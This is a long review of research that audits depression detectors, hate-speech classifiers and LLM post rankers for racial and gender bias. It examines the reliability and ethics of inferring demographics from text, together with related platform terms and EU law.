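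They also calculated what share of each topic's use came from users the detector had misclassified. For the One Direction topic in Multitask, this was 95% among men of color and 9% among White women. For a topic about internet celebrities, it was 99.9% among men of color and 0.2% among women of color. Figures this extreme suggest that a few users wrote nearly everything on the topic, and that those users could largely determine the group's F1.

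In CLPsych, one of the topics with the highest error rates consisted of words from African-American English. Misclassified users accounted for 58% of the topic's use among women of color and 25% among White women. The researchers suspect that the detector is too sensitive to this language because its training data contained few examples of it. A race classifier can use the same words to identify Black women with high confidence, which could help explain why women of color scored so low in CLPsych with filtered labels.

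The topics also suggested that some users had the wrong demographic labels. Among users labelled as White women in Multitask, the topics most typical of controls included one in Arabic and one in African-American English, and Aguirre and Dredze suggest that some of these users may not be White. This evidence is weak, because White people can use African-American English and a classifier with four categories has to put Arabic speakers in one of them. The classifier was built for US racial groups but may also have labelled British users, since another topic included words such as "mum", "mate" and "london", and Aguirre and colleagues could not restrict the datasets to Americans.

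### Reddit users who stated their gender

Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, used self-reported gender instead of inferring it from text. They collected posts from two Reddit forums, r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, where many users display their gender in a tag next to their name. This gave them 15,140 men and 11,241 women. They excluded another 59 users who had displayed both genders at different times, then downloaded everything the remaining users had posted on Reddit in 2019.

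The researchers counted users as depressed if they had posted in the forum r/depression that year. Only about 5% of men and 6% of women had, so the researchers included few of the other users as controls, which gave a roughly balanced sample of 1,541 men and 1,325 women. They removed the r/depression posts and words that reveal a diagnosis, then trained one detector on men and another on women.

Both detectors did better on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 on men and 0.707 on women. Training on women did not remove the difference, which suggests that the lower scores on women were not due to a lack of examples. Both detectors also flagged too many women as depressed.

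The difference could still be due to chance. The test sets contained about 308 men and 265 women. If the scores are accuracies, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers tested both detectors on the same people, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

Errors in the depression labels could also create a gender gap. People sometimes post in r/depression to get advice about a friend or relative, and Sherman and colleagues would have counted them as depressed. If women did this more often than men, the detector would appear to miss more depressed women even if it worked equally well for both. Correct gender labels wouldn't fix these errors. Users who display their gender may also differ from those who don't.

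Sherman and colleagues found that "my mum" predicted depression among men but membership in the control group among women, while "my son" did the reverse. The word "trump" predicted depression among women and was neutral among men. Such differences would be hard to trust if gender were inferred from text, because family words and politics can also affect which gender a classifier assigns.

Aguirre and colleagues found almost no difference between White men and White women, with women slightly ahead in both datasets. The two studies differ in platform, definition of depression and labelling method, so the contrast can't be attributed to inferred labels.

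### Black and White Facebook users

The best evidence on race comes from people who reported both their race and their symptoms. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 US Facebook users who agreed to share their status updates. Half were Black and half were White, and the researchers matched the two groups by age and gender. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that scores depression severity from 0 to 27.

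White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants' use of these words did not change with severity. Black participants used them more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the result. Topics about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging also became more common with depression, but only among White participants.

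The researchers then trained one model on White participants and another on Black participants, using similar amounts of data. Each model predicted the questionnaire score from word sequences, dictionary categories and topics. The researchers tested both models on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

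| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Each group had 434 people, which gives each correlation a margin of error of about 0.09, so the difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the squared correlations, the model trained on White participants accounted for about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores and under 2% in Black participants' scores. Training on Black participants did not help. Models using BERT, an early language model, showed the same pattern. When trained on White participants, their correlations were 0.347 for White participants and 0.104 for Black participants.

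These results, based on much better labels, support two findings of Aguirre and colleagues: detectors can do worse on Black users, and a shortage of training data from Black users is not the whole reason. The result for "I" also fits the absence of a pronoun effect among people of color on Twitter. But Rai and colleagues did not report results for men and women separately and had no Asian or Hispanic participants, so their study can't explain why women of color scored 0.41 in one Twitter dataset and 0.91 in the other.

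Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in ways they did not measure, including tone of voice. In a published reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the result may arise because Facebook posts are public, and Black users who expect prejudice may keep talk of mental illness for private conversations. De Freitas adds that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more text from the internet and may interpret Black writers' language better.

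Both points are reasons not to conclude that depression has no effect on Black people's language. They matter less when auditing a detector that uses public posts, because no such detector, whatever its model, can find signs that people leave out of their posts. The point about newer models can be tested, and language models have improved greatly since BERT. A better model might find signs in the posts that word counts miss.

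Rai and colleagues' data would also allow a direct test of inferred labels, which the study did not include. A researcher could run a text-based race classifier on the participants' posts and compare the gap calculated from the inferred labels with the gap for self-reported race.

### Interviews, speech and language models

Other researchers have audited depression detection outside social media, where it is easier to ask people about themselves. In *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik, 2022), language models predicted symptoms from people's written answers about sources of stress. Demographic groups described different stressors, and these differences affected how well the models worked.

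*Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) found no large gap between self-reported ethnic groups in a model that its developers did not adjust for any group. Performance was lower for Hispanic participants but close to the overall level for every group. It was nearly equal for men and women in the main test set and better for women in a second set.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compares an older type of detector with a large language model. It uses transcripts from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews designed to support the diagnosis of depression and similar conditions. The depression labels come from a questionnaire. The collection also records participants' gender and race, so the researchers did not have to infer them.

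The older detector was Mental-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text about mental health. The researchers trained it further on the interviews. Its recall differed by 14 points between men and women. It was 25 points lower for African American participants than for White participants, and 71 points lower for Hispanic participants than for White participants. Changing the training to focus on the group with the largest error narrowed these gaps.

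GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, needed only an instruction and one example interview. It found 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men, a smaller gap than Mental-RoBERTa's. Telling it to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes narrowed the gender gap further. The model was also fairer than Mental-RoBERTa across races, but racial gaps remained, and neither the fairness instruction nor more examples reliably reduced them.

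Junias and colleagues had recorded labels but too few participants with depression to measure the racial gaps precisely. The analysis included only 21 White, nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression. Detecting depression in one more of the Hispanic participants would raise recall for that group by 33 percentage points.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) tested a voice-based detector on the same interviews. Before any correction, its F1 was 0.64 for women and 0.58 for men. Detectors therefore did better on women in both studies of these interviews, the reverse of what Sherman and colleagues found on Reddit. But because both studies used the same participants, this shared result could reflect who took part.

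## Audits of hate-speech detectors and content ranking

Audits of hate-speech detectors usually infer the dialect of a tweet and use it as evidence of the author's race. In 2019, two teams tested detectors on African-American English, using the dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from neighbourhood census data. Both teams concluded that the detectors were biased against African Americans. One team also ran its detectors on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, and the gap on those tweets was only a quarter to a third as large.

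### Flagging rates by dialect

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained one detector on each of five published datasets of abusive tweets. Each detector was a logistic regression that used single words and sequences of two or three words. The researchers used the same simple method for all five because they expected any bias to come from the training data.

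They then ran the detectors on the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had scored for dialect. A user counted as Black-aligned if the dialect model assigned, on average, at least 80% of the user's language to its "Black" category and at most 10% to "Hispanic" and "Asian" combined. They defined White-aligned users by the same rule, using the "White" category. This gave 1.1 million tweets from Black-aligned users and 14.5 million from White-aligned users. The next table shows the share of each group's tweets that the detectors flagged, with each dataset named after its creators or lead creator.

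| Training data | Who labelled it | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 16,849 tweets | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, 6,909 tweets | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson, 24,783 tweets | US crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck, 20,360 tweets | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
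| Founta, 91,951 tweets | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Only the detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy data flagged White-aligned tweets more often than Black-aligned tweets in any category. It classified 0.3% of White-aligned tweets as racist, compared with 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets.

With over a million tweets in each group, gaps this large can't be due to chance. But nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse, so the figures are shares flagged, not error rates. If Black-aligned tweets contained more offensive language, an accurate detector would also flag more of them. Davidson and colleagues expected racist speech to be more common in White-aligned tweets, because African Americans are often its targets, but they couldn't test this without labels.

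As a partial check, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "a", which African Americans typically use harmlessly. It occurred in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, the detector trained on the Davidson data classified 57.8% of the Black-aligned and 64.5% of the White-aligned tweets as hate speech, so the gap reversed. It still classified a larger share of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive (41.8% against 34.7%). Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the detector trained on the Founta data classified 7.4% of the Black-aligned and 2.7% of the White-aligned tweets as hate speech.

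For the Davidson data, tweets with the n-word contribute 2.25% × 57.8%, or 1.3 points, to the 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets classified as hate speech, but only 0.1 points to the 1.9% for White-aligned tweets. The word therefore accounts for about 1.2 points of the 3-point gap, or 40%. The same calculation for the Founta data gives 38%.

The dialect model can use the same word as evidence, so a user who often writes it is more likely both to reach the 80% cut-off and to have tweets flagged by a detector. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have enlarged the gaps, and they write that a thorough test would need true labels for both abuse and race.

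Some of the bias probably began when researchers collected the training tweets. The Davidson dataset came from a search of Twitter for terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in African-American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. A follow-up, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020), found that some topics in the Founta data were both strongly associated with the dialect and disproportionately labelled abusive.

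### False positives and self-reported race

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured classifiers' errors as well as how often they flagged tweets. They trained neural networks on the Davidson and Founta datasets and tested them on held-out tweets from the same datasets. They could calculate false positive rates because annotators had labelled these tweets.

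The network trained on the Davidson data wrongly classified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The network trained on the Founta data wrongly classified 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African-American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English. It made the opposite error more often on White-aligned tweets, labelling 30.5% of those that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam as normal, compared with 4.2% of those in African-American English.

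The 46.3% false-positive rate for African-American English is based on a small share of the tweets in that dialect. The network classified 94.3% of all the African-American English test tweets correctly, so it wrongly classified at most 5.7% of them as offensive. If those were 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets, then the annotators judged at most about 12% of the African-American English tweets non-offensive. Despite the high false-positive rate, overall accuracy was higher for African-American English than for White-aligned English (87.5%), so accuracy can be very misleading in such an audit.

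The false positive rates are also measured against the annotators' labels, which may be wrong. If annotators wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a detector that also flagged it would be counted as correct. The true false positive rate on African-American English could therefore be higher than the measured one.

Sap and colleagues then applied both networks to two other collections of tweets. One consisted of the tweets Blodgett and colleagues had scored, limited to those with a dialect probability above 80%. The other contained 5.4 million tweets by participants in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey, who included 374 African-American and 3,184 White users. The next table shows the average probability the networks gave that a tweet was offensive or abusive, not the share of tweets they would flag.

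| | "Offensive" (Davidson data) | "Abusive" (Founta data) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African-American English | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Tweets by self-reported African Americans | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Tweets by self-reported White users | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The gap in the "offensive" score is 20.2 points by dialect and 6.5 points by self-reported race. For the "abusive" score, the gaps are 13.2 and 3.4 points. The chance of being labelled offensive is twice as high for the dialect but about 1.5 times as high for users who identify as African American, although it is up to twice as high for both according to the paper's abstract.

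If Black users write many of their tweets in standard English, we would expect a smaller gap between Black and White users than between dialects. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of Black users' tweets and 5% of White users' tweets were in African-American English, and that the detector's score depended only on dialect. A gap of 20.2 points between dialects would then produce a gap of 0.35 × 20.2, or 7.1 points, between Black and White users. A large dialect gap and a much smaller racial gap can therefore both be correct.

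The 80% cut-off also acts as a high-confidence filter, so it may have enlarged the gap between dialects. The two collections contain different tweets from different years, so comparing them can't isolate this effect.

The survey result is the best evidence in either 2019 paper that detectors treat Black users differently. But it is a comparison of average scores that doesn't account for which tweets were offensive, and Sap and colleagues say they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The survey also had only 374 African-American participants, so a few who tweet a lot could shift the average.

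### What annotators knew about the author

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators mark African-American English as offensive because they don't recognise the dialect. They tested this on 1,351 tweets with three groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race, again based on the inferred dialect. Five workers in each group rated each tweet.

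| Share answering "yes" for tweets in African-American English | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the tweet offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves. Everyone rated the same tweets, so their content can't explain the differences. Annotators' labels evidently depend on who they think wrote the tweet, and a detector trained on labels from people who saw only the text will learn their first impressions.

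The experiment doesn't establish which ratings are right. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The workers also relied on an inference about the author's race. If a White user wrote the tweet, telling workers that the author was probably Black would have made them lenient for the wrong reason.

### Dialect as a stand-in for race

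Both teams used dialect as a proxy for race and acknowledged that the two don't always match. Davidson and colleagues argue that using African-American English at least suggests closeness to African-American communities, but add that their cut-off may miss people who switch between dialects. Yet they also draw a conclusion about people rather than dialect, that detectors trained on these datasets would "systematically penalize African-Americans more than whites".

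To estimate how a detector's bias against a dialect affects different groups of people, an auditor needs to know how much of each group's writing is in the dialect. The dialect score is a poor guide to this. Among the survey participants, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the score and identifying as African American. An audit of dialect would also miss any unfair treatment of Black users that is unrelated to dialect, such as flagging posts that describe experiences of racism.

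One reply is that penalising a dialect is a harm in itself, whatever the writer's race. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that when a system judges posts by their surface features, it silences speakers of a dialect because their ordinary speech resembles abuse. (Two of the three work for Tuteliq, an online safety company.) *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) makes a similar point about customer service and education, where software that misreads the dialect can deny people access to services or penalise them unfairly.

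An auditor can test whether a toxicity detector penalizes African-American English without knowing anyone's race. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of phrases with the same meaning, because differences in topic or authorship can't explain a gap in their scores. Sap and colleagues entered some into Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African-American English understand as harmless, scored 95%.

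The reply supports a claim about language, but it doesn't justify a figure for Black users. A platform measuring how many Black users lose posts, or a court considering racial discrimination, needs the smaller figure for Black users themselves, which is harder to estimate. The distinction also affects the remedy. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a detector less sensitive to a dialect can leave its speakers less protected from abuse written in that dialect, so auditing only false positives could lead to a change that hurts the people it is meant to help.

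### Labels from photos and from checking by hand

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, inferred demographics from profile photos rather than text, because a hate-speech detector takes the same text as input. They used Face++, a face-recognition service, and compared White with non-White users. Their English dataset contained 83,077 tweets by 64,067 users, and their Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish datasets were smaller.

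They reported each detector's bias as the sum of the absolute differences between each group's error rate and the overall rate. With two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the sum equals the gap between the groups. In English, the gap in false positives was between 3 and 6 points for three of the four detectors, and the gap in missed hate speech was 2 points or less. The fourth detector, based on BERT, had gaps below 1 point, but it could barely tell hate speech from other tweets, and a detector that guesses will have similar error rates for every group. Because the measure ignores direction, the figures do not show which group had the higher error rate.

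These gaps are far smaller than the 37 points that Sap and colleagues found between dialects (46.3% against 9.0%). Random labelling errors are unlikely to be the main reason. Annotators who looked at the photos of 50 English-language users agreed with Face++ on race for 90% of them. If 90% of the users in each group were labelled correctly, the measured gap would be only a fifth smaller than the true one, so a measured 6 points would correspond to about 8. More likely reasons are that many tweets by Black users are not in African-American English and that the non-White group also included Asian and Latino users. The studies also used different detectors and partly different datasets.

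Huang and colleagues argue that inferred groups can reveal bias even when they don't match the attributes they are named after. If a detector works worse for one group of photos than for another, something is wrong, whatever the people in the photos would call themselves. This argument is sound when an auditor finds a gap, as long as the auditor describes the groups accurately as people whom software classified by appearance. It doesn't show that a detector is fair when the auditor finds no gap, because errors in the labels can hide one. Huang and colleagues also concede that these errors may be more common in some groups than in others.

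In Huang and colleagues' data, the n-word was among the words that best predicted a White user, the reverse of what Davidson and colleagues had found. Huang and colleagues present this as a benefit of labels that don't depend on text, but how researchers collected the tweets may matter just as much. The strongest predictors of a non-White user included "freebsd" (an operating system) and "feminism", which suggests that a few online disputes dominated part of the data.

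Ahmed and colleagues studied detectors that flag whole accounts as hateful, using 4,972 Twitter users whom annotators had classified. To improve the text-based labels, they checked the dialect model's results by hand and removed 32 users. They then compared the remaining 136 African-American users with the other 4,836.

| Detector | False positive rate, African-American users | False positive rate, other users |
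|---|---|---|
| Text and account data | 20.3% | 14.8% |
| Same, plus summary figures about the user's network | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Best model that learns from the retweet network | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The African-American column covers 128 people and excludes another eight whom annotators had labelled hateful. The margin of error around 20.3% is about 7 points, so the 5.5-point gap in the first row could be due to chance. The zero in the last row is too low to be due to chance.

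The larger problem is that Ahmed and colleagues checked only the users whom the dialect model had already marked as African-American, so the check could remove users wrongly placed in the group but not add those the model missed. If 9.1% of the 4,972 users were Black, as among all 4,132 participants in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey, the sample would include about 450 Black users, and roughly 315 of them would be in the comparison group. The other 136 would be the minority whose tweets are most typical of the dialect.

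The missing users would make up only about 6.5% of the comparison group, so they would hardly change its rate, but they could greatly change the rate for Black users. If the first detector treated the missing users like everyone else in the comparison group, its false positive rate for all Black users would be about 16%, and the gap would shrink from 5.5 points to under 2. A better check would also sample users from the comparison group to determine how many are Black.

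The check was also not fully independent of the dialect model. For most users only the text was available, so the lead author judged race from the same tweets that the model had scored. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend labelling the whole dataset by race.

### Moderation by language models

Platforms are now replacing older detectors with large language models that follow a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems and Perspective API on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that their targets have reclaimed. At least five annotators from the targeted community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way.

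Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative and the best was 0.04. WildGuard, an Allen Institute for AI model built mainly to moderate conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions helped some models, including GPT-4o, but made others worse.

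The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which may have lowered these scores because a system that sees only the text can't know this. Other experiments supplied that information. According to *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o's decisions matched human judgments when it could take account of the author's demographics, particularly on reclaimed slurs. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared several models with 1,854 people on simulated posts. Larger models came close to human judgment, but the study found pervasive demographic biases. On a real platform, a model that needs the author's race to judge a slur would often have to guess it.

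Simpler tests give mixed results. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication gave moderation systems sentences that combined a slur with praise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used detector of the older kind, scored African-American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

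The early finding about language therefore still holds for many systems in use, most clearly for reclaimed slurs. Several of the language models in these tests are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may interpret context better. The newer studies use selected posts, constructed sentences or simulated authors, so they can't provide a newer estimate of the 1.5 ratio that Sap and colleagues found for users who had reported their race.

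### Ranking posts by authors whose race is known

A ranker can disadvantage a group by showing its posts to fewer people, even if it removes nothing. Pagan and colleagues tested this with 10,000 posts by the 1,000 X users who had answered the YouGov survey, so they didn't have to infer anyone's race.

The researchers sorted the posts by date into 100 pools of 100. Three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each chose the top ten posts from every pool. The researchers varied the instruction in six ways, from "Rank these posts" to a request for posts that would generate debate. They also varied what the models could see, from the text alone to the text with likes, follower counts and the author's survey answers. All combinations used the same pools.

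When the models saw only text, Black authors' share of the recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the posts passed over. This difference is substantial because Black respondents made up only 8.6% of the panel. If they wrote the same share of the posts, their share of the recommended posts was about 18% to 30% lower than their share of the rest. Telling the models each author's race and other traits hardly changed the result.

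With the neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts the models recommended than among the rest. The models also recommended longer, more negative and more opinionated posts more often. This can favour one group of authors over another if the groups write about different things. Age is the clearest example, as 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over were about news and social issues, compared with 15.3% of those by people aged 18 to 24.

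Pagan and colleagues tested how much of the racial gap the posts' content could explain. They fitted a regression that compared posts within the same pool, first with only the authors' demographics and then with topic, length, sentiment and other features added. With demographics alone, all three models were significantly less likely to choose posts by Black authors. After the other features were added, the difference remained significant only for Claude.

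The other two models may still treat Black authors unfairly. An effect that is no longer significant may still exist, and a preference for certain topics lowers the visibility of Black authors whether or not a regression can explain it. The adjustment may also remove some of the effect of dialect, because one of the content features was a toxicity score from Detoxify. Detoxify's developers also made toxic-bert, the detector that rated African-American English as more toxic in Ghimire's test.

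Inferred labels would have made the gap harder to detect. When an audit compares a group's share of two sets of posts, random labelling errors multiply the difference by r − e, where r is the share of the group's members whom the classifier labels correctly and e is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly places in the group. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' DistilBERT model labelled 67% of Black users and about 16% of others as Black, which gives a factor of 0.51. With random errors, the measured gap would have been 0.8 to 1.4 points. It could have been larger or smaller if the classifier and the ranker responded to the same features of the text.

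The estimate is imprecise even with self-reported labels. The panel included only about 86 Black authors, and the same posts appeared under every instruction, so there is less independent evidence than the number of trials suggests. The panel was also older and more politically centrist than X users overall. The models ranked fixed pools of posts without tailoring them to a particular user, while a real feed also depends on what each user has read and whom they follow.

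## Objections to inferring race and gender, and the rules that apply

Some objections to inferring race and gender apply however accurate the labels are. The categories leave some people out, the users never agreed to be labeled, and the same tools can help someone single out members of a minority. Platform rules and European law also restrict the practice, regardless of accuracy.

### People without a category

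Gender classifiers for text label each user as male or female. The race classifiers of Wood-Doughty and colleagues assign each user to one of four groups, so a user who is both Black and Latina gets only one label. When the researchers collected training data from profile descriptions, they left out people who named a country of origin, such as "Colombian", and members of smaller groups, such as Native Americans. They could not check finer categories because their survey data covered only the four groups.

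*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) measured what happens to people outside such categories. It compared survey answers from 19,924 authors of social science articles with the output of four gender tools and four race tools, all of which rely mainly on names. Every gender tool was wrong about all 139 nonbinary respondents, because none has a category for them. Genderize.io, the most popular of the four, had an overall error rate of only 4.6% but was wrong about 57% of transgender respondents. Of the transgender people it got wrong, 92% were also nonbinary.

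The race tools also failed some groups much more than others. The best one misclassified 14% of respondents overall, but about 55% to 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "other". These figures are lenient because Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. Names and posts contain different clues, so a text classifier would have different error rates for race. But a gender classifier with two possible answers would still be wrong about every nonbinary person, whatever its training data.

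In a typical audit, this error hardly changes the figures for men and women, because few people are nonbinary (0.7% of the survey's respondents). But the audit then doesn't show how well the system works for nonbinary users. Asking people their gender would not fill this gap by itself. At a rate of 0.7%, the 2,800 users in the Multitask depression dataset would include about 20 nonbinary people, too few for a reliable comparison. But by asking, the auditor would at least know whom the results leave out and could recruit more of them.

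Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, gives researchers four guidelines:

- State what they mean by "gender".
- Use gender only if the research question requires it.
- Explain how they assigned it to people.
- Respect the difficulties some people have with the question.

Larson considers people's own answers about their gender the gold standard, but warns that the options they are given matter too. For example, Burger and colleagues took users' gender from their blog profiles without reporting which options the blog sites offered or how many users gave no answer. Aguirre and colleagues later trained their gender classifier on those labels, so some users in its training data may have had to pick a gender that did not fit them.

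In an earlier study, Larson let participants describe their gender in their own words and got eight different labels, including "Fem" and "Cis Male". Larson sorted these into two groups called "Gender F" and "Gender M", to make clear that the researcher had created them. An auditor can similarly write "users labelled female" instead of "women". This is a more honest way to report the results, but it doesn't include anyone the categories left out.

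A reviewer of Larson's paper worried that telling researchers to avoid gender would discourage them from checking their systems for bias. Larson agreed that gender is necessary for such checks and asked only that researchers follow the other guidelines from the start.

Lockhart and colleagues are more sceptical. They note that researchers rarely infer sexuality, disability or class from names, even when the information would be useful, and argue that inferring race and gender is seldom better justified. They conclude that sometimes researchers should not do it. They make an exception for studies of how other people perceive someone, which would cover an audit of how users treat one another but not an audit of depression detection.

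### Consent

Twitter's privacy policy told users that the company made public posts available to the world. Wood-Doughty and colleagues concede that many users may still not know what researchers do with their posts. In the United States, university ethics boards have generally exempted the passive study of public posts from the rules on research with human participants, and a board exempted the team's own public health research. An exemption lets researchers study posts without asking users, so it doesn't show that users agreed.

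Inferring someone's race also goes further than reading their posts, because it produces information that the person may have chosen to leave out. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of people who publish under initials or choose an androgynous name so that others can't assume their gender. A tool that guesses anyway overrides that choice. Lockhart and colleagues also cite research in which people considered being misgendered by an algorithm more harmful than being misgendered by a person.

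The usual reply to objections is that an audit reports only group averages, so no user is treated differently because of a label. This is a good answer to worries about what happens after the inference, provided the auditor keeps the labels private, but it doesn't address objections to the inference itself.

Researchers can ask a small number of users for permission, as Rai and colleagues did on Facebook, but they can't ask the people in old datasets that lack names or accounts. An audit based on consent also leaves out everyone who refuses.

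### Misuse

A program that finds Black users for an audit can also find them for someone who wants to harass them. Wood-Doughty and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that platform moderators could use the same tools to detect automated harassment. They also argue that harassment of minorities is already very common without such tools, so researchers and moderators would gain more from the tools than harassers would.

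The team lets anyone download its code but shares the datasets and trained models only with researchers who have approval from an ethics board and sign an agreement. The agreement allows analysis of populations and forbids analysis of individual users, including targeting people by race.

These limits protect users less than they did in 2020, because a language model can now guess a user's race or gender without any of the team's data. In Pipal and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku often refused to label users, but a small model on the researchers' own computer labelled nearly everyone. Errors are also less of an obstacle to a harasser than to an auditor. A harasser can target only the users with the most confident labels, while an auditor who looks only at those users may measure the gap incorrectly.

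Restricting the tools to aggregate results protects privacy but does not make the results accurate. Lockhart and colleagues also recommend aggregate use, meaning estimates such as the share of authors who are men, checked against a survey of the same population. They warn against using inferred gender as a variable in a regression, because the errors are related to other traits. A fairness audit is more like the regression, since it compares results between people with different labels. An audit can therefore comply with the data agreement and still do what Lockhart and colleagues advise against.

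### What goes unseen without labels

The main argument for inferring race is that discrimination is hard to detect without knowing people's race. The practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed were familiar with this problem.

Regulators in the United States have acted on this argument in lending. Xin and colleagues explain that federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, except for mortgages, generally also forbids them to ask applicants their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau therefore relied on inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether such guesses could support actions with large legal and financial consequences, and politicians and researchers debated the issue for years.

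The argument for inference is strongest when nobody can ask people their race and the inferred labels are good enough to reveal a real gap. It is much weaker when the audit could survey a sample of users, or when the labels are so poor that a large gap would look small. A company could cite an audit with such poor labels as evidence that its system is fair, which might be worse than having no audit.

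### X's rules for developers

Researchers usually download posts from X through its API, an interface for computer programs, and must accept the company's terms to do so. Under X's *Restricted use cases*, they may not infer a user's racial or ethnic origin or store such an inference. The ban also covers health, so it applies to depression detectors, but it does not list gender.

The page makes an exception for aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs, and that complies with the law and X's other terms. In a shorter summary for developers, X says only that such analysis "may be allowed for research purposes". An auditor could try to qualify by labelling users temporarily, counting how many the audited model flags in each group, and saving only the totals. But the ban covers inferring a trait as well as storing it, so it is unclear how much inference the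 exception permits in producing those totals. Without user-level records, the auditor also couldn't recheck the labels or compare them with users' own answers later.

Surveys fit the rules better. X allows researchers to link an account to outside information about its owner if the owner expressly agrees, for example by giving their handle when signing up. The wording of the ban also doesn't cover race that users report themselves, because that isn't an inference.

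X's *Developer Policy* also requires researchers to get written permission to publish findings that measure or try to identify content that breaks X's rules. Much hate speech breaks those rules, so X could use this clause to block an audit of how well detectors find it. The policy applies even to people who get posts from another researcher.

X's *Developer Agreement* (2025), last updated in October 2025, forbids using X's content to train a "foundation or frontier model". A unigram classifier is neither, but the shorter summary lists training any machine-learning model as prohibited, except X's own model, Grok. Researchers who break these terms risk losing access to the data.

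### European law on inferred traits

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers scientific research, if EU or national law provides for it and requires safeguards. Gender is not a special category, but it is still personal data, so a researcher needs a legal basis for processing it.

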